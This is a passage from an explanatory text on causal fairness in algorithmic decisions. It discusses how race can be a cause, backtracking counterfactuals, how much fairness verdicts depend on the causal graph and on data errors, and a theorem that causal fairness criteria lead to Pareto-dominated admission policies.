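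This answers the claim that a causal effect of race must exclude everything associated with race. However, it brings the causal measure close to a group statistic. If prosecutors received real files at random and these were the actual rates, the 20 points would be the difference in charging rates that demographic parity compares. The figure would be causal in the sense that a different file leads to a different decision, but it would not show whether prosecutors were responding to race or to neighbourhood.

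Leavitt's definition also requires group membership to be determined separately from the other traits. He ties membership to actual or presumed descent, so a White arrestee in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still White. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept this for individuals, as they accept that some Catholics skip Mass, but their objection is about what the category would mean if the whole pattern of traits in the group changed.

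### Describing race at two levels

Mossé and colleagues accept that race can't change separately from its constituents, but deny that this stops it from being a cause. Similarly, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Both explanations are correct, at different levels of detail. Nobody can make the object red without giving it a particular shade, but its redness still causes the pecking.

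In the same way, they treat race as a high-level description of lower-level attributes and relations. An *alignment* specifies which combinations of these attributes and relations count as which race. Race then causes an outcome if changing race changes the outcome by changing the attributes that constitute race. An analyst can use one graph for each level, but must not put race and its constituents in the same graph as separate causes.

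The analogy works less well when the constituents have different effects. Every shade of red makes the bird peck. But suppose changing the name on a résumé raises the callback rate by 3 points and changing the university raises it by 10. If both are constituents of race, race has no single effect size. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate versions of the framework, in which the separate effects are close to their average, but effects of 3 and 10 points would not be close enough.

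The alignment also involves a contestable judgement about whether a feature is part of race or only an effect of it. An employer who marks applicants down for attending a historically Black university is responding directly to race if attendance is part of being Black, but to a mediator if attendance is only an effect of race. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice needs moral and empirical argument, and they see making it explicit as the advantage of their framework.

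### Keeping gender fixed and changing the background

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid interventions on race or sex. They use *backtracking counterfactuals*, which keep all the causal equations and the person's sensitive attribute fixed and change the background factors. In Maria's case, this means asking what would have had to be different for her to get an interview as a woman, rather than whether she would have got one as a man.

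In the hiring example, an applicant needs a model score of 75. The table shows how large U_T, the personal component of the test score, must be for the applicant to reach 75.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering degree | −4 | 0 |
| Humanities degree | 11 | 15 |

Maria has a humanities degree and a U_T of 6, five points less than she needed. Among people with the same degree, women need a U_T four points lower than men do because of the verbal section. But 70 percent of women have humanities degrees and need a U_T of at least 11, while 70 percent of men have engineering degrees and need at least 0.

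Bynum and colleagues turn such comparisons into fairness criteria. The analyst chooses an *opportunity set*, the changeable characteristics that represent a person's opportunities. One criterion requires that, among the imagined circumstances that lead to a given decision, these characteristics have the same distribution for every group. Other criteria compare how much people would have to change to get a different decision.

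One test of the approach used simulated hiring data with age as the sensitive attribute. When qualifications were balanced across age groups, models that ignored age and age-related circumstances met the criterion for individuals. When one qualification depended on age-related circumstances, no model met it, not even one that decided at random. Similarly, on the law school data, no model, including one built to be counterfactually fair, met the criterion when the opportunity set included the admission test score.

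If a coin flip fails a criterion, the criterion is measuring inequality in society as well as the fairness of the decision. Bynum and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the process behind the unequal qualifications needs to change. An employer might reply that it can't change that process. If the analyst considers the inequality acceptable and leaves the qualification out of the opportunity set, models can pass the criterion again.

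The proposal avoids changing anyone's race, but it still needs structural equations. The model for the law school data, for example, calculates test scores from race and sex. Someone who thinks educational opportunity is part of what race is could object to listing the two as separate variables.

### Verdicts that depend on the graph

Even if the effect of race or sex is well defined, an analyst may not be able to find it. Rahmattalabi and Xiang warn that slight errors in a causal model can greatly change conclusions about fairness, and cite a 2022 study of causal discovery by Rūta Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues.

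The invented records of 24 applicants can illustrate how the result depends on the algorithm used to learn the graph. Women and men had equal hiring rates overall, but women had a higher rate among applicants for fixed-hours jobs. Suppose a much larger dataset has the same rates. An algorithm that uses independence tests and assumes faithfulness draws no arrow between gender and hiring, because they are independent overall. But they are dependent among applicants for the same type of job, so the algorithm has to make job type an effect of both. The resulting graph implies that gender has no effect on hiring, and that the hiring decision influences which job people apply for.

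If the analyst specifies that people apply before the firm decides, the algorithm can no longer reach the second conclusion. The simplest graph that fits then has arrows from both gender and job type to hiring. If there are no hidden variables, being a woman directly raises the chance of being hired by 17 percentage points, and the effect through job type cancels this increase. The same data lead to opposite conclusions about direct discrimination, depending on one piece of background knowledge.

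Hidden factors can create an apparent effect too. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let H be an unrecorded factor, such as growing up in a technical family. Suppose that

skill = A + H + noise

rating = skill + cH + noise

H and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance one. Managers treat women and men alike, since A doesn't appear in the second equation. For someone whose gender and skill are known, the best estimate of H is (skill − A)/2. The average rating is therefore

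skill + c × (skill − A)/2

The coefficient on A is −c/2. If c is 0.4, an analyst who adjusts for skill will find that managers mark men down by 0.2 points. This is because a woman with the same skill as a man is more likely to come from a technical family, which also raises her rating.

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst reverses this calculation and reports how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, here c = 0.4. Readers can then judge whether a factor that strong is plausible. Researchers have developed such methods for causal fairness, including one from 2020 that tests how hidden confounding affects counterfactual fairness.

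Some assumptions cannot be tested, however. In Silva's example of scores measured against each group's average, whether the prediction is counterfactually fair depends on an unobservable correlation between the scores a person would get as a woman and as a man. Changing the person's gender typically moves the prediction by about 0.45 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, and by a full standard deviation if it is 0.5.

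### Errors in the data

Statistical criteria don't need a causal graph, but their results can also depend on assumptions nobody has checked. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three problems with data:

- The label may be a poor substitute for what matters, as when managers' ratings stand for the quality of employees' work.
- The data may leave out part of the population, as when a bank knows only whether its past borrowers repaid.
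- The organisation's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank charges one group higher interest and makes default more likely.

Their detailed list covers 12 common fairness datasets that relate to a real decision. All 12 have at least one of these problems, and eight have all three.

To measure the consequences, Fawkes and colleagues draw a causal graph of the problem and set a limit on how large the problem can be, such as 5 percent wrong labels. A computer then searches all causal models that match the data and stay within the limit to find the smallest and largest values the fairness measure could have. If the range is wide, the true value could be far from the measured one.

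The study applied this method to 14 datasets, training 18 classifiers on each by combining three types of model with six parity criteria. Even small errors could make a result meaningless. Demographic parity held up best, equalized odds was more fragile, and predictive parity was generally the most fragile.

One test used a model trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds. If up to 5 percent of the labels were wrong and up to 5 percent of the population were missing, the true violation could be as large as the measure allows. One likely reason is that women with high incomes make up only about 4 percent of the Adult records, so a 5 percent error could affect all of them. Wrong labels can't affect demographic parity, though missing people can.

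Extra assumptions can narrow the range, but the result can be misleading. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the label records only reoffending that the authorities detected. Suppose every recorded reoffender really did reoffend, and detection within each racial group doesn't depend on the defendant's features. The recorded reoffenders are then a representative sample of all reoffenders in the group, so a model misses the same share of both, however much crime goes undetected. But if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the second assumption is false. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

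They also tested three causal measures: the total effect, the spurious effect and the share of people whose prediction would change if their sensitive attribute did. The possible error in each grew in proportion to the share of the population missing from the data. For example, suppose the prediction would change for 10 percent of the people in the data, and 5 percent of the population is missing. The true share is then between 9.5 percent (0.95 × 10), if no missing person's prediction would change, and 14.5 percent (9.5 + 5), if all of theirs would.

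This doesn't make causal measures more reliable than equalized odds. The test assumed that the analyst already knew how many predictions would change among the people in the data, which is usually the hardest part. Causal measures can be distorted by people missing from the data and by an incorrect causal graph at the same time.

### When every stakeholder prefers another policy

A causal criterion could be well defined and correctly measured and still lead to bad decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants. Its stakeholders all want more graduates, and they value admitting students from an underrepresented group to different degrees. For each stakeholder, the value of admitting an applicant is

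chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group

where λ is zero or positive and varies between stakeholders. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy, without admitting more students, that every stakeholder prefers.

| Criterion | What it requires of the college |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not |
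| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates among applicants who match on chosen features and on whether they would graduate if admitted and if rejected |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission if an applicant's race were different |
| Path-specific fairness | The same chance of admission if race were different along the unfair paths |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, equal shares in each group who would have graduated if admitted |

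Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of the first four criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

The proof for counterfactual equalized odds starts from the fact that an undominated policy must use a cut-off within each group. If the college rejects one applicant and admits another from the same group who is less likely to graduate, every stakeholder would prefer to swap them. With two groups, the college must therefore choose two cut-offs. Together, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates determine both.

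The college cannot adjust the cut-offs any further to equalize admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. The cut-offs might admit 80 percent of the future graduates in both groups, but 40 percent of the non-graduates in one group and 30 percent in the other. If those two rates happened to match, a tiny change in the applicants would make them differ again. To equalize them, the college would have to abandon the cut-offs and accept weaker applicants over stronger ones from the same group. The proofs for the next three criteria follow the same pattern.

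The argument doesn't depend on causality. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the theorem is no reason to prefer equalized odds to a causal criterion.

### Admission by lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, a third of them from an underrepresented group. Members of this group have had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers their average preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score and can admit half of the applicants. Better-prepared students are more likely to graduate, and admission raises everyone's odds of graduating by about 65 percent.

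For each of the five criteria, the researchers found the policy that a stakeholder with λ = ¼ would like best among those that satisfy it. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of admission. The same lottery was best under path-specific fairness, even though the only forbidden path ran from race through educational opportunities directly to test scores.

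Under the simulation's equations, the lottery would admit about 16,700 members of the underrepresented group, and about 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate. If the college instead admitted the higher-scoring half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, it would admit as many students from the underrepresented group, and about 38,000 students in total would graduate.

The hiring example shows why counterfactual fairness can leave only a lottery. Suppose the firm knows just the gender and degree subject of its applicants, and it interviews female engineers with probability p. All of these women would also have studied engineering as men, so male engineers must have the same probability p. But only three sevenths of the male engineers would have studied engineering as women, and the rest would have studied humanities. If q is the probability for women with humanities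 degrees, counterfactual fairness for the male engineers requires

3/7 × p + 4/7 × q = p

This is true only if q equals p. All the men with humanities degrees would have studied humanities as women, so their probability must also be p, and the firm has to give everyone the same chance.

Adding a feature unaffected by the attribute doesn't solve the problem. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score. The lottery result wouldn't hold if belonging to one group changed every applicant's score by the same number of points, because cut-offs that differed by that amount would be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely.

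Counterfactual predictive parity is the criterion that can be an exception to the theorem, because it places only one requirement on the rejected applicants. A college can sometimes meet it with the right cut-offs, without making every stakeholder worse off. But the researchers prove that this is impossible in some common situations in which the underrepresented group has a lower average graduation rate. With the same cut-off for everyone, rejected members of that group would typically have a lower chance of graduating than other rejected applicants. To equalize the chances, the college would have to set a higher cut-off for the underrepresented group, which would reduce both diversity and the number of graduates.

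### Whether the goals already contain the disputed judgement

The theorem covers only stakeholders who agree on how to rank applicants within each group. Suppose one applicant went to a good school and has a 60 percent chance of graduating, while another in the same group went to a poor school and has a 55 percent chance. Every stakeholder in the admissions example must prefer the first. Someone who wants to compensate for poor schooling might prefer the second, and the theorem doesn't show that this person would be worse off under a causal criterion.

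The stakeholders also care only about who gets in. A person might instead believe that race should not affect anyone's chances, even if the college then produces fewer graduates. Other people's preference for a different policy doesn't refute this belief, though it does show what would be lost by acting on it.

Graduation may itself reflect unfair treatment. If a college supports some students badly, they are less likely to graduate, and a policy that maximises graduations will admit fewer of them. Silva makes a related argument about lending. A lender may correctly predict that an applicant's business is more likely to fail because of prejudice in the community. He thinks that refusing the loan treats this failure as inevitable, when governments or charities could share the risk. Similarly, universities could make it easier for struggling students to transfer to another programme. Silva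 concedes that without such help, approving the loan may leave the applicant in debt, so ignoring the risk may not help them.

Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness applies to predictions about individuals, and a college can then add other rules, such as a minimum number of students from a particular background. This gives the college more freedom, but it doesn't remove the lottery problem. If race and test score are the only inputs, the prediction must still be the same for everyone, by the same reasoning. To avoid this, the college would need more information about applicants, or a causal model that lets it infer their background factors exactly.

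The theorem also has limits. It doesn't establish how much worse a dominated policy is, and the loss could be very small. It applies only to criteria that are met exactly, so a college that tolerates small differences may have better options. The preferred alternatives generally use a different cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid.

In some applications, removing an effect only slightly reduces accuracy by the usual measure. Rahmattalabi and Xiang trained a model to predict arrests after police stops as if officers had perceived everyone as White from the search onwards. The groups' predicted arrest rates differed by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 7.6 to 9.6 points for three standard fairness methods. The model was 92.1 percent accurate, and the others were 92.4 to 93.3 percent accurate. Because the labels were recorded arrests, some of the lost accuracy may come from no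 longer reproducing the racial difference in arrests.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend openly stating preferences for diversity and other goals and choosing the policy with the best expected results. Choosing that policy still requires causal reasoning, because the college has to estimate how admission would change each applicant's chance of graduating. They acknowledge that estimating such effects and finding out what people value are difficult.
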